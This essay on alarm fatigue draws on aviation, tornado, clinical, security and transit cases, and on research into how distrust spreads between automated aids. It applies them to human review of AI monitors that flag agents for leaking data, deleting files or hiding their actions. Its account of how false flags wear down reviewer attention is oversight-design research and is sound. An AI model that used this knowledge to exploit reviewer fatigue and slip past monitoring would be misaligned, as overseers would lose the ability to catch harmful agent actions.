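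Even at a precision below 1%, most of these controllers said they still looked at the alerts. They may have overstated how often they did, but the conditions were favourable. The system raised only about one alert a day, and a controller can probably recognise a duplicated aircraft at a glance. They also had other, more accurate tools for spotting conflicts further ahead. But the seven controllers who inhibited the alerts worked under the same conditions, and they are the clearest case of source discounting in the air traffic research.

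### Tornado warnings and the people who hear them

Tornado warnings go to people who usually can't see the danger. About three in four warnings from the US National Weather Service are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in effect. Meteorologists call this proportion the false alarm ratio. It equals 100% minus precision, so the precision of these warnings is about 25%.

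*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tested for a cry-wolf effect by comparing areas with different false alarm ratios, using casualty records that began in 1986. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after accounting for tornado strength, how often tornadoes hit the area and how much notice the warning gave. Casualties are the most serious outcome that any of the field studies measured. But the study had no record of whether victims heard the warning or how they responded. People may have learned to distrust warnings, but some unmeasured difference between the areas could also explain the result.

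Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 households in US counties that had recently had a tornado or a tornado warning and asked what they had done. The calls covered 17 events between 2008 and 2010 and were finished within about a month of each. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action. A ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any action, and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter as opposed to doing nothing. Not having a family emergency plan went with about the same drop in the odds of acting as a false alarm ratio nearly 40 points higher.

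These households' beliefs about false alarms did not match their county's record. Nearly 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale where 1 meant "never", although the actual false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. Once Trainor and colleagues allowed for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict people's ratings, and the ratings did not predict what people did. This is odd if people stop responding because they notice false alarms and conclude that the warnings are unreliable, though they could be learning from experience in a way that they can't report. They also disagreed about what a false alarm is. While 35% described a warning that somebody had issued without good cause, which implies that the source did something wrong, about 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen.

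Another possible explanation is how the researchers calculated the ratio. Each county's ratio included the year of the event they asked about, and their statistical model did not include the storm's strength. If the event was itself a false alarm, it would have raised the county's ratio a little, and residents would also have had less reason to shelter, since no tornado came. Two of the 17 events were false alarms, while others produced violent tornadoes. Some of the apparent cry-wolf effect may therefore be people responding sensibly to what they saw outside. The response rate was also only 11%, and because the 804 households were spread across only 17 events, the comparison between counties rests on far fewer than 804 cases. Trainor and colleagues also urged caution about the result.

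Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find a cry-wolf effect. They surveyed more than 4,000 people online in the southeastern United States, where false alarms are especially common. The average participant lived in a county where about 87% of tornado warnings over five years had been false, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. Participants' average estimate was only 39%. The actual false alarm rate in their county did not predict whether they reported acting on a warning. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, the opposite of what the cry-wolf effect would predict. One possible reason is that people who take shelter are more likely to notice when no tornado comes.

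The survey also asked people who had not acted on a warning to choose their reasons from a list. The most common reason, chosen 1,341 times, was the belief that the storm was not a threat. Participants chose a previous experience that suggested they were not in danger 868 times, and disbelief in the alert's accuracy only 459 times. The most common reason looks more like disagreement about a particular storm than distrust of the source. Previous experience could reflect either. People who had sat through several harmless warnings might have learned how rarely a tornado hits any one house, without trusting the forecasters any less.

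Their predictions about their own behaviour were mixed too. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 55% said they would be more likely to look for other information before deciding whether to act. Looking for more information is reasonable when there is time, but people may have only minutes before a tornado arrives.

False alarms about tornadoes may well reduce protective action, and the casualty data are a good reason to take that possibility seriously. But the two surveys of behaviour disagree, and neither shows that distrust is the cause. Lim and colleagues cite one study, by Ripberger and colleagues in 2015, that does link false alarms to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker responses, but it measured only how people intended to respond to future tornadoes.

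### Doctors and security analysts

Hospitals and clinics use software that warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and other risks, and doctors override many of these alerts. We can tell very little from a high override rate alone about whether doctors are responding well, although researchers often treat it as evidence of alert fatigue.

Suppose the software raises 100 alerts, of which 10 are right, and a doctor overrides 90 of the 100. If the doctor reads each alert and accepts the 10 that are right, every override is correct. If the doctor accepts 10 alerts regardless of their content, on average only one of those will be right. The override rate is 90% in both cases. To tell them apart, somebody has to review the overridden alerts and judge whether each override was correct, as Wickens and colleagues judged whether each unanswered conflict alert was true.

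Many overrides are probably correct, because a doctor often knows something that the software doesn't. The record may list an allergy to a drug that the patient has since taken without trouble, or the doctor, like a controller who acts before the alert, may already have arranged the recommended blood test. Some overrides also seem to result from overload. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when they received more of them per visit. If every override reflected a considered judgement about the patient, the number of other reminders should have made little difference, unless the extra reminders were also worse. Clinical overrides are therefore probably a mixture of correct dismissal and overload, with some discounting of alerts that repeat what the doctor has already rejected.

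Security analysts have the job that most resembles reviewing an AI monitor's flags. They work in security operations centres, where software alerts them to possible attacks on an organisation's computers, and nearly all of the alerts are false or harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* draws on research by Alahmadi and colleagues to describe three ways analysts cope: they write rules that suppress whole groups of alerts, skim the queue for alerts marked as severe, and depend too much on the severity scores their tools assign.

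These habits have different causes. A blanket rule is the most durable form of source discounting, because it dismisses every future alert of that type, whatever it contains. Skimming by severity is mainly a response to overload, since analysts with time to read everything would not need to skim. Analysts who depend on the severity score no longer trust the tool to detect real problems, but they still trust it to rank how serious those problems would be. A company could easily miss this distinction if it only asked analysts whether they trust the tool.

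The evidence of harm in real workplaces is weaker than the number of complaints suggests. Alahmadi and colleagues collected analysts' impressions that their decisions got worse under sustained false alarms. The survey of the field proposes measuring this directly, as the fall in an analyst's accuracy over a shift, and also counting the share of alerts that nobody investigates. But only a small part of the 87 main studies it reviews come from working centres, and most of the rest tested software on public datasets or in simulations. Analysts' accounts are good evidence that analysts suppress and skim alerts, but they can't show how many alerts about real attacks go unread as a result, partly because the analysts who suppressed them would not know.

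### A collision on the Washington Metro

Serious accidents give a better idea of the harm a missed warning can do. On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reported in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) that nine people on the moving train died, including its operator, and that emergency services took 52 people to hospital.

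The Metro's automatic control system divides the track into sections, each with an electrical circuit meant to detect any train in that section. The circuit near Fort Totten had a fault. According to an NTSB recommendation letter, the first train stopped there because it was no longer receiving speed commands and did not have enough momentum to roll into the next section. When investigators examined the equipment after the crash, the circuit showed the section as vacant even though both trains were still on it.

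The accident involved two warning failures. The faulty circuit was a miss, because it failed to warn the system controlling the second train of a real danger. In the control centre, staff did not pick out the real signs of trouble from the routine alarms. The accident shows that routine alarms can hide a fatal fault, but not whether the cause was overload, habituation or distrust. The controllers might also have believed the alarms but learned that nobody would act on a report.

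The Metro had also missed a chance to find the fault without relying on the alarms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later used the collision as a lesson for its own industry. NRC's *June 2009 Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2011) recounts that the Metro had developed a better test for track circuits after a near collision at Rosslyn in 2005, but had never adopted it across the system. The test would have identified the faulty circuit before the accident. Without it, the Metro depended more heavily on somebody noticing the right alarm. The investigators also blamed the lack of a safety culture, so the crash was not purely a failure of the people who watched the alarms.

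A single accident also can't show how often dismissing alarms does harm. Investigators look closely at the alarms before a disaster, but almost nobody looks at the weeks when staff dismissed similar alarms and nothing went wrong.

### Investigators and the tips from Meta

In February 2026, US child abuse investigators testified that many of the AI-generated tips they receive from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, are "junk". Technology companies send reports of suspected abuse, known as CyberTips, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. The investigators are in much the same position as a reviewer of AI flags, but if they dismiss a real tip, a child may continue to be abused.

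According to Hughes (2026), in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*, a report for the legal news service MLex, the jury heard on 24 February that Meta had sent NCMEC an overwhelming number of tips while allowing groomers to reach children on its platform. That many tips could overwhelm investigators even if every one were good.

Meta disputes criticism of its reporting. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley on 19 May, Meta (2026) said it was disappointed by how NCMEC had described its CyberTip programme in a March letter. It pointed to more than a decade of work on policies and technology, and to its extensive collaboration with NCMEC. Meta was responding to NCMEC rather than to the investigators who testified, and the work it cited doesn't show what share of its tips are useful.

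The testimony is strong evidence that some investigators regard tips from Meta, as a group, as "junk", and someone who thinks of them that way may well give the next one less attention. But it doesn't show how many tips were wrong, whether investigators now open them later or less often, or whether any child came to harm because nobody read a tip. Investigators could use the word and still check every tip because of what is at stake. The testimony is less informative about behavior than the account of the Carnation resident who distrusted her siren, because she described what she would do when it next sounded.

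### What separates the cases

No field study has varied working conditions to see which ones prevent a cry-wolf effect. The settings differ in many ways at once, so any explanation of the pattern is partly a guess. The table roughly compares the four differences that seem most likely to matter.

| Setting | Independent evidence | Time to decide | Cost of responding | Feedback on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
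| Air traffic conflict alerts | Radar, often before the alert | Very short | A glance or an instruction to a pilot | Nearly always, and at once |
| Tornado warnings | The sky, television and neighbours | Minutes | An interruption, or leaving home for people in mobile homes | Patchy, with no official notice of a false alarm |
| Clinical alerts | The patient and the records | Seconds during a visit | Small each time, but repeated | Often late or never |
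| Security alerts | Logs that take work to read | Minutes to hours, with a queue waiting | An investigation | Only if somebody investigates |

Independent evidence probably matters most. Someone who can see the danger directly can check each alert without relying on the alarm's record. This is why a controller can ignore half of all conflict alerts without missing the true ones. When people have no other evidence, they can judge an alert only by that record, and a run of false alarms gives them a reason to do nothing.

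Time affects whether people can use such evidence. People with a few minutes to spare can check a doubtful warning, as many of those surveyed by Lim and colleagues said they would. Controllers have very little time, but they are usually already familiar with the traffic when the alert arrives. The worst case is an urgent flag about something the reviewer has not been following. An engineer who has two minutes to decide whether to halt an agent, and hasn't seen any of its work, will probably judge the flag by the monitor's reputation.

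How many false alarms people can tolerate depends on how much effort each response takes. The West African controllers received about one conflict alert a day and could judge it quickly, so most of them still looked even though only 0.6% of the alerts were genuine. An analyst with hundreds of alerts that each took twenty minutes could not check them all, however conscientious they were. Precision alone is therefore a poor guide to whether reviewers will keep heeding a monitor, because the number of flags per reviewer and the time each takes can matter as much.

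Feedback lets people correct a mistaken opinion of a source. Controllers see whether the aircraft would have come too close, so they learn even from alerts they ignored. An analyst who suppresses an alert learns nothing from it. Tornado warnings fall in between. People usually find out if a tornado destroyed the next street, but they may never hear that one touched down in a field ten miles away, so they may count a true warning as false.

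Most people who review an AI monitor's flags are in a position more like the security analyst's than the controller's. They first hear about a session when the monitor flags it, they have to read the log to find out what happened, and nobody tells them about the flags they closed unread. An engineer who works alongside a single agent and follows what it does is in a position more like the controller's, and could probably tolerate a monitor that was wrong half the time. That engineer might keep paying attention to the monitor's flags while a central review team handling flags from a thousand agents stops, even if the monitor's precision is the same for both.

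## Whether distrust of one monitor spreads to others

A central review team usually handles flags from several monitors. One might look for leaked passwords, another for deleted files, and a third for agents that hide what they are doing. If most of the password flags are false, reviewers may stop reading them. They may also begin to doubt the other two monitors, even if those are much more accurate.

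There are two hypotheses about whether distrust spreads between monitors. Under component-specific trust, people judge each monitor by its own record, so a bad monitor doesn't reduce trust in a good one. Under system-wide trust, people judge the monitors as one unit, so the bad monitor lowers trust in the good one and the good one raises trust in the bad one.

Distrust of one component could also spread only partly to another. As Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) explain in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, researchers count any spread between components as system-wide trust, even if people still trust the good component more than the bad one. A finding of "system-wide trust" can therefore mean anything from a slight loss of trust in the good component to equal trust in both.

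### What a shared queue does to a good monitor

Suppose monitor A raises 500 flags in a month and 1% of them are right, while monitor B raises 20 and half are right. Both feed one queue, and the reviewer tracks only how often its flags are right overall.

| | Flags | Real cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Monitor B | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Shared queue | 520 | 15 | 2.9% |

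This reviewer expects 2.9% of B's flags to be right, but the actual share is about 17 times higher. The queue's record is so poor because A supplies 96% of the flags.

In the earlier example, a ten-minute check was worthwhile only if at least 1 flag in 12 was right. The queue as a whole falls below that rate, so a reviewer who judges flags by its overall record would stop checking them altogether. Ignoring monitor B's 20 flags would save 200 minutes but miss 10 of the 15 real cases.

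Distrust that spreads only partially does much less damage. Suppose the reviewer's estimate for B is a weighted average of B's own record and the queue's. With equal weights, the estimate is about 26%, still well above 1 in 12. The queue's record would need about 88% of the weight before the reviewer gave up on B. A weaker monitor would lose the reviewer's trust more easily. If B had needed 100 flags to find its 10 real cases, the queue's record would need only about 22% of the weight.

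Distrust can also spread to a monitor that has no record yet. A reviewer who expects a new monitor to be like A, and so right about 1% of the time, has no reason to open its first flag and may never learn that it is better. A reviewer who does open the flags will still be slow to trust it. Under the Beta model, a reviewer who keeps a separate tally for the new monitor but starts from Beta(1, 99) will, after seeing 10 correct flags out of 20, expect only about 9% of the next ones to be right.

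### The gauge experiments

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested the two hypotheses against each other. They had 36 people monitor two gauges during a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, give the reliability levels as 100%, 85% and 75%. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one overall estimate of reliability, as the system-wide trust hypothesis predicts.

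This was a small study at one university. It used only two gauges, so the unreliable aid made up half the system. People might find it easier to single out one bad aid among many good ones. They might also keep better track of each aid if they were not busy steering.

A four-gauge experiment by Rice and Geels in 2010 tested both possibilities, using three perfect aids for every imperfect one and no tracking task. Rice and colleagues report that distrust still spread, although the errors this time were misses instead of false alarms. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, a 2011 conference paper by Geels, Rice and colleagues on a four-gauge task, reports that information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance. But how often people agreed with each aid still pointed to a "largely" system-wide strategy. The word "largely"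 suggests that people separated the aids to some degree.

Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) used eight gauges in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. One gauge's aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. People depended less on the seven perfect aids whether the unreliable one raised false alarms or missed failures. False alarms spread more distrust than misses did, and they reduced both compliance with the perfect aids' alarms and reliance on their silence. This is a problem for AI monitoring because harmful sessions are so rare that nearly all of a monitor's errors are likely to be false alarms.

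These experiments are better evidence that distrust spreads than of how much harm it does. If each of the eight gauges came up equally often, someone who pooled them completely would think each aid was about 96% reliable. That only slightly underestimates a perfect aid, and should hardly change how a sensible person uses it. Monitors in a real queue don't contribute equally. In the shared queue, the bad monitor supplies nearly all the flags, so the same pooling lowers B's perceived reliability from 50% to 2.9%.

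Some evidence suggests that the spread of distrust affects people's work as well as their opinions. Lopez and colleagues cite a 2011 flight-simulation study by Bean, Rice and Keller in which people who adopted system-wide trust did worse with every subsystem, including the reliable ones. Lopez and colleagues also reviewed studies that found slower responses and more double-checking of aids that were working perfectly.

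### Spread to unrelated devices and to people

The gauges all did much the same job, so treating them alike was fairly natural. Rice and colleagues asked about devices with less in common. In an online survey, 94 Americans imagined a four-hour flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake and that the pilot had blamed the automation, while the rest read about an uneventful flight. Everyone then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back video screen. In a second survey, 120 people imagined driving a rental car and rated devices such as the cruise control and the antilock brakes. Some were told that the car's low-fuel light was faulty.

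In both surveys, people who read about the failure trusted the devices less, including those that had not failed. The effect was large by the usual standards, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation in ratings that an effect accounts for, after setting aside variation due to the other effects in the analysis) of 0.37 for the flight and 0.33 for the car. But these figures include the failed device itself, so they overstate how much distrust spread to the others. The drop in trust also varied a great deal between devices, which would not happen if people treated everything on board as a single unit.

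Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, gave the oxygen-mask story to 392 people, half from India and half from the United States. They also asked how much participants trusted the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. Even when they excluded the masks from the analysis, the mask failure lowered trust in the other devices and in the people (partial eta squared = 0.18). American participants reacted more strongly than Indian participants.

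Feelings about the event explained part of the drop. Rice and colleagues similarly found that how negatively people felt when automation failed predicted who would lose trust in the working devices, accounting for about a fifth of the variation. None of the other traits they tested predicted this, including age, gender, income and education.

If reviewers react the same way, a run of false flags could also lower their trust in the engineers who maintain the monitors. Those engineers would then find it harder to persuade anyone that a later version was better.

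Some of this spread is reasonable, however. The passengers knew nothing about the autopilot's record, so the failed masks were their only evidence of how well the airline looked after its aircraft, and it was sensible to trust the maintenance manager a little less. In the gauge experiments, people repeatedly saw the good aids be right and still trusted them less. Those experiments are therefore better evidence of a mistake, even though the surveys produced more striking results. The surveys also asked members of the public about imagined events, and pilots might have answered differently.

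### When trust stays separate

In two studies from the 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Participants lost trust in that subsystem but not in the other two.

Lopez and colleagues point out that these studies were among the very few to last several days and among the few to find component-specific trust. Most of the others tested undergraduates with little experience of the system. People may start by treating a new set of devices as one unit and learn to tell them apart later. Reviewers work with the same monitors for months, so they should have time to learn the differences, but they can do so only if they keep checking flags from each monitor.

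Workload is another possible explanation. Lopez and colleagues note that the studies that found system-wide trust often put people under time pressure or gave them a second task. These people may have had little attention left to track each monitor's reliability separately. A reviewer with a long queue probably faces similar demands, which makes these less encouraging studies more relevant.

Rice was an author of the two-, four- and eight-gauge studies and of both survey papers, so some of their agreement could come from a shared method. But other researchers have found similar effects with simulated drones. In a 2016 study by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, feedback on each component's performance led people to trust the components unequally, but the bad one still lowered trust in the good ones. The field's definition counts this as system-wide trust, even though people partly separated the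 components.

Making monitors look different does not seem to be enough to stop distrust of one from spreading to the others. Kluck and colleagues (2018) had people identify targets with four drones. For half the participants the drones looked alike, and for the other half they differed in colour, wing shape and size. Distrust spread in both groups. Participants presumably noticed the differences but still thought of the drones as the same kind of thing.

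Lopez and colleagues gave 82 students a simulated smart home in which voice assistants adjusted the lights in four rooms. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, while the rest had four, each with its own name and voice. The lights worked perfectly in every room for 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living-room lights failed 40% of the time, while those in the other three rooms kept working perfectly.

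With four voices, trust in the living-room lights fell from 45 to 24 on a 100-point scale, and trust in the other rooms did not change significantly. With one voice, trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to about 65. Lopez and colleagues interpret the one-voice result as system-wide trust, because a fault in one room changed opinions of the others.

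The students with one voice came to trust the working rooms more, whereas a company with a good monitor would worry about trust falling. The contrast with the broken room may have made the working rooms seem better. The students may also just have been learning that those rooms were reliable, since trust of around 46 was far too low for lights that had never failed. Because distrust did not spread even with one voice, the experiment cannot show that separate voices would prevent it. The number of voices also had no statistically significant effect on how much students used each room's automation. Both groups used the living-room automation less after it became unreliable, but used the automation in the other rooms no less than before.

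### Generalising from one AI system to others

People also draw conclusions about AI systems they have never used. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) report 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care hours had been sharply cut. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

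On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. A similar study of people who worked or had trained in computing and other high-tech fields found a gap of nearly the same size. In another study, the gap did not depend on people's scores on a test of knowledge about AI. Engineers who review flags may therefore be no less likely than anyone else to let distrust of one monitor spread to others.

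Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. To test this, they told some participants that different contractors had trained the algorithms and that the algorithms had very little in common. The rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, and the gap between algorithms and people was no longer significant. But the researchers also told these participants that the algorithms would be hard to group together, which comes close to telling them how to answer.

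The gap between algorithms and people also disappeared when participants read that the second algorithm would only assist a person, who would make the final decision. Reviewers make that decision themselves, whereas the participants were judging the arrangement from the outside. Because the studies compared algorithms with people, they show that AI failures generalise more widely than human ones, but not how much trust the second algorithm lost.

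*The AI Double Standard*, by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), examined moral judgements. In one experiment, people read about a named assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work. When the assistant was an AI, they thought worse of AIs in general, but when it was human, they did not think worse of humans in general. Giving the AI a name did not stop people from generalising from it. False flags are a different kind of failure, since few reviewers would think a monitor had raised one out of malice.

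Evidence from people who used an AI suggests that their opinion of its competence at one task partly carries over to the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested 240 people who used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed across the three tasks. People who rated its accuracy 10 points higher than others did at the end of one task began the next expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate.

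This could mean that experience on one task shaped expectations for the next, or that some people are optimistic about AI whatever the task. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, a 10-point difference went with a statistically insignificant rise of 0.4 points, but the check had little statistical power because each person moved to a new task only twice. The AI's actual performance may be a better guide, since it does not depend on anyone's outlook. When the AI had been 10 points more accurate on one task, people began the next expecting about 0.9 points more. Expectations therefore probably carried over to some extent, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

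Biswas and colleagues also found that people revised their beliefs at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. A reviewer who starts with a low opinion of a good monitor may therefore need a longer run of correct flags than the Beta model implies.

The spread of distrust seems to have been clearer where people used several different algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that people were less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms after one performed badly.

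A company might also use an AI model as the reviewer, at least for a first pass. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust between AI agents by how often they paid to check a teammate's work. The agents checked less as the teammate built up a good record. After a single failure, some models resumed checks on only the teammate that had failed, while others became more cautious about the whole team. AI models therefore seem to show both component-specific and system-wide trust, and a company could test which one a model tends towards before giving it a queue.

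No one in these AI studies reviewed warnings from several monitors. The gauge experiments come closest to that task, and the AI studies suggest that the same tendency applies to modern systems. We can only guess how strong it would be in a team of experienced reviewers.

### When several monitors should count as one

Monitors can share a name, a vendor, a screen or an underlying model, and none of the experiments compared these directly. The gauges shared a screen and a task. The passengers grouped together devices and crew that had little in common except the airline. People did not judge the drones separately despite their different colours and shapes, but they did seem to judge algorithms from different contractors separately. One possible explanation is that people care less about how monitors look than about whether they have the same origin. If so, five monitors sold under one product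 name would tend to share a reputation, even if different teams had built them from different models.

Doubting one monitor because another gave false alarms is justified when their errors have a common cause. Most of the false conflict alerts in West Africa came from duplicated aircraft, so controllers would have had good reason to doubt other alarms that used the same position data, but not those that used different data. Two AI monitors could similarly share a fault if both read logs from a tool that labels test passwords as real.

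A company can look for a common cause by checking whether two monitors raise false flags on the same sessions. Suppose two monitors each have the 1% false-alarm rate from the first example and watch the same 100,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful. If their errors are independent, they will have about 10 false flags in common. If they have 600 in common, the errors almost certainly share a cause.

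The overlap also makes agreement between the two monitors weaker evidence of harm. Both should flag about 9 of the 10 harmful sessions. If their errors are independent, about 47% of the sessions that both flag are harmful, so a reviewer should take these very seriously even though less than 1% of each monitor's flags are correct. If they share 600 false alarms, the figure is only about 1.5%, because a second flag from a monitor with the same fault adds little evidence.

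Two monitors with low overlap in the sessions they flag may still share a flaw. One developer might set the threshold too low on both, so that both raise many false alarms but on different sessions. A shared underlying model is also weaker evidence of similar precision than it seems, because the monitors' precision can differ greatly if they look for different things or use different thresholds.

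Sometimes it is right to stop using every component even if only one is faulty. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when all its subsystems work. A set of monitors is rarely like that, since one can find a data leak while another is broken.

A shared cause of false alarms usually affects only some of a monitor's flags. If monitors A and B both mistake test passwords for real ones, a reviewer has good reason to doubt password flags from either, but no new reason to doubt B when it reports that an agent has sent customer data to an outside server.

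## Setting the monitor so that enough of its flags are right

A company can avoid much of this distrust by calibrating each monitor before reviewers see any of its flags. The people setting it up run the monitor on real sessions, estimate how common the problem is, check how many flags are right and choose a threshold. They also test the monitor on severe cases they have written or collected, because weeks of ordinary traffic may not contain any.

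### Calibrating a monitor

The base rate is hard to measure directly. If 10 sessions in 100,000 are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, that works backwards from how often an imperfect judge gives a verdict. For a monitor, it becomes:

base rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

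For the monitor in the first example, which flags 1.0094% of sessions, the formula gives the correct base rate of 0.01%. But if the team had measured the false-alarm rate as 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula would give about 0.12%, nearly 12 times the correct rate. If they had measured it as 1.1%, the formula would give a negative rate. The correction is useful for common problems, such as a formatting error in a tenth of sessions, but not for rare ones.

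For a rare problem, it is better to estimate the total number of harmful sessions by starting from the flags. The team reads a random sample of flags in full and checks each against the log. The share that are right gives the monitor's precision. Multiplying the precision by the number of flags gives the number of harmful sessions caught, and dividing that by the catch rate gives the total. The sample has to be fairly large. A team that labels 300 flags and finds none right can be about 95% confident that precision is below 1%, but can't tell 0.9% from 0.1%.

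Choosing a threshold means deciding whether the extra flags from a looser setting are worth checking. Suppose a strict threshold produces 20 flags a month, of which 9 are right, and a looser one produces 220, of which 10 are right. The looser setting finds one more incident but requires 200 more checks. If a check takes ten minutes and a missed incident takes up 100 hours, the looser setting looks worthwhile, because about 33 hours of extra checking saves 100 hours.

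That calculation assumes that reviewers keep checking. Overall precision has fallen from 45% to 4.5%, and the reviewer in the earlier example had reason to stop once fewer than 1 flag in 12 (about 8%) was right. If reviewers stop, the company misses the nine incidents it would have caught at the old threshold, as well as the tenth. The threshold should therefore depend on how reviewers will respond to the flags as well as on what each flag is worth.

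The team can't measure how often the monitor misses harmful sessions by labelling its flags. The monitor in the example misses one harmful session in every 200,000, so no realistic sample of unflagged sessions would be large enough to measure the rate either. The team therefore needs a separate set of severe cases to measure misses.

### The MagicSchool evaluators

Millions of teachers use MagicSchool's AI tools. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how the company recalibrated its evaluators, language models that each check the tools' responses for one kind of failure. One flags responses that mishandle a student in crisis, another flags false facts, and another flags unearned praise. Analysts use the flags to decide whether to change the product. A separate system sends teachers urgent warnings.

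Most of the flags in the analysts' queue had become false alarms. Over six months, the evaluators made 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 failures. The team had a second model re-examine all the flagged failures, and it did not corroborate 94% of them. The second model could have been wrong in some cases, but reviewing flags that are so rarely corroborated is a poor use of analysts' time.

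The team made three changes across 21 evaluators. First, most evaluators now run the same model on the same case up to five times and raise a flag only if every run finds a failure. Second, the team chose a model separately for each evaluator. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many judgements of tone and teaching quality, and GPT-5.4 on structure and mathematics.

Third, the team narrowed the definitions of failure so that fewer responses met them. Depending on the evaluator, a failure now had to be unambiguous, dominate the response, or be visible in the response as a whole rather than in one checklist item. For example, the old definition of excessive praise counted any response with three praising phrases close together, so it flagged friendly feedback that also contained specific corrections. The new definition requires at least five, and the praise must visibly crowd out the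 teaching.

Rohlfs and colleagues tested the evaluators before and after the changes on 2,482 synthetic cases, most of them designed to be borderline but acceptable. The evaluators first raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were right. After the changes they raised 88, of which 43 (48.9%) were right. The number of correct flags rose, so the improvement did not come only from flagging less. Some of that rise may be due to a difference in checking, because the team sorted the first set of flags using fixed rules plus human judgement but examined all of the second set by hand.

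Precision also varied widely between evaluators, around the average of 48.9%. Of the 88 flags, all 30 from the evaluators for malformed and cut-off responses were right, while all 20 from the evaluator for incomplete answers were wrong. Of the other 38, 13 were right. An analyst would have reason to read every flag about a cut-off response and ignore those about incomplete answers, so a company should set a minimum precision for each monitor as well as for the queue.

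The changes to the definitions seem to have mattered most. When the team tried panels of three runs on their own for three of the most important evaluators, flags fell by only about 40%. Five evaluators ended up with a single run, including one for reading level that went from flagging 11.28% of the test cases to none. Another five, which checked whether responses followed instructions, never reached an acceptable flag rate, and the team did not deploy them. Each had to check a long list of instructions that changed with every conversation. Rohlfs and colleagues now think it would be better to build a narrow evaluator for each of the most important instructions.

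To check that the evaluators still caught serious failures, the team also wrote 570 severe cases. The new versions caught all of them, while some of the old ones had missed a few. But each evaluator had only 12 to 79 cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5% at 95% confidence. The cases were also synthetic and deliberately obvious. The team dropped any that people found borderline or on which people and AI judges disagreed, so the set left out the kind of case that an AI judge is most likely to miss.

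Rohlfs and colleagues chose their settings using the same 2,482 cases they report results for, so precision may be lower on new cases. They also did not measure whether analysts behaved differently afterwards. Analysts who had learned to dismiss the old flags may have gone on dismissing the new ones, even though a queue with 88 flags is surely easier to read than one with 4,002.

### What unanimous panels can do

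If a monitor's runs are independent, requiring several of them to agree before flagging a session can remove most false flags while keeping most true ones. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of flagging a harmless but ambiguous session and a 95% chance of flagging a harmful one. The chance that three runs all flag the session is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if it is harmless and 86% if it is harmful. Compared with a single run, requiring three to agree removes 91% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones.

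Runs of one model are not independent, because the model repeats some of its mistakes. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate might flag the same 1% of harmless sessions every time, perhaps because it always mistakes test passwords for real ones. Requiring three runs to all flag a session would then leave the false-alarm rate at 1%. If instead 3.3% of harmless sessions were ambiguous and each run had an independent 30% chance of flagging each of them, one run would still have a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but requiring all three to agree would cut it to about 0.09%.

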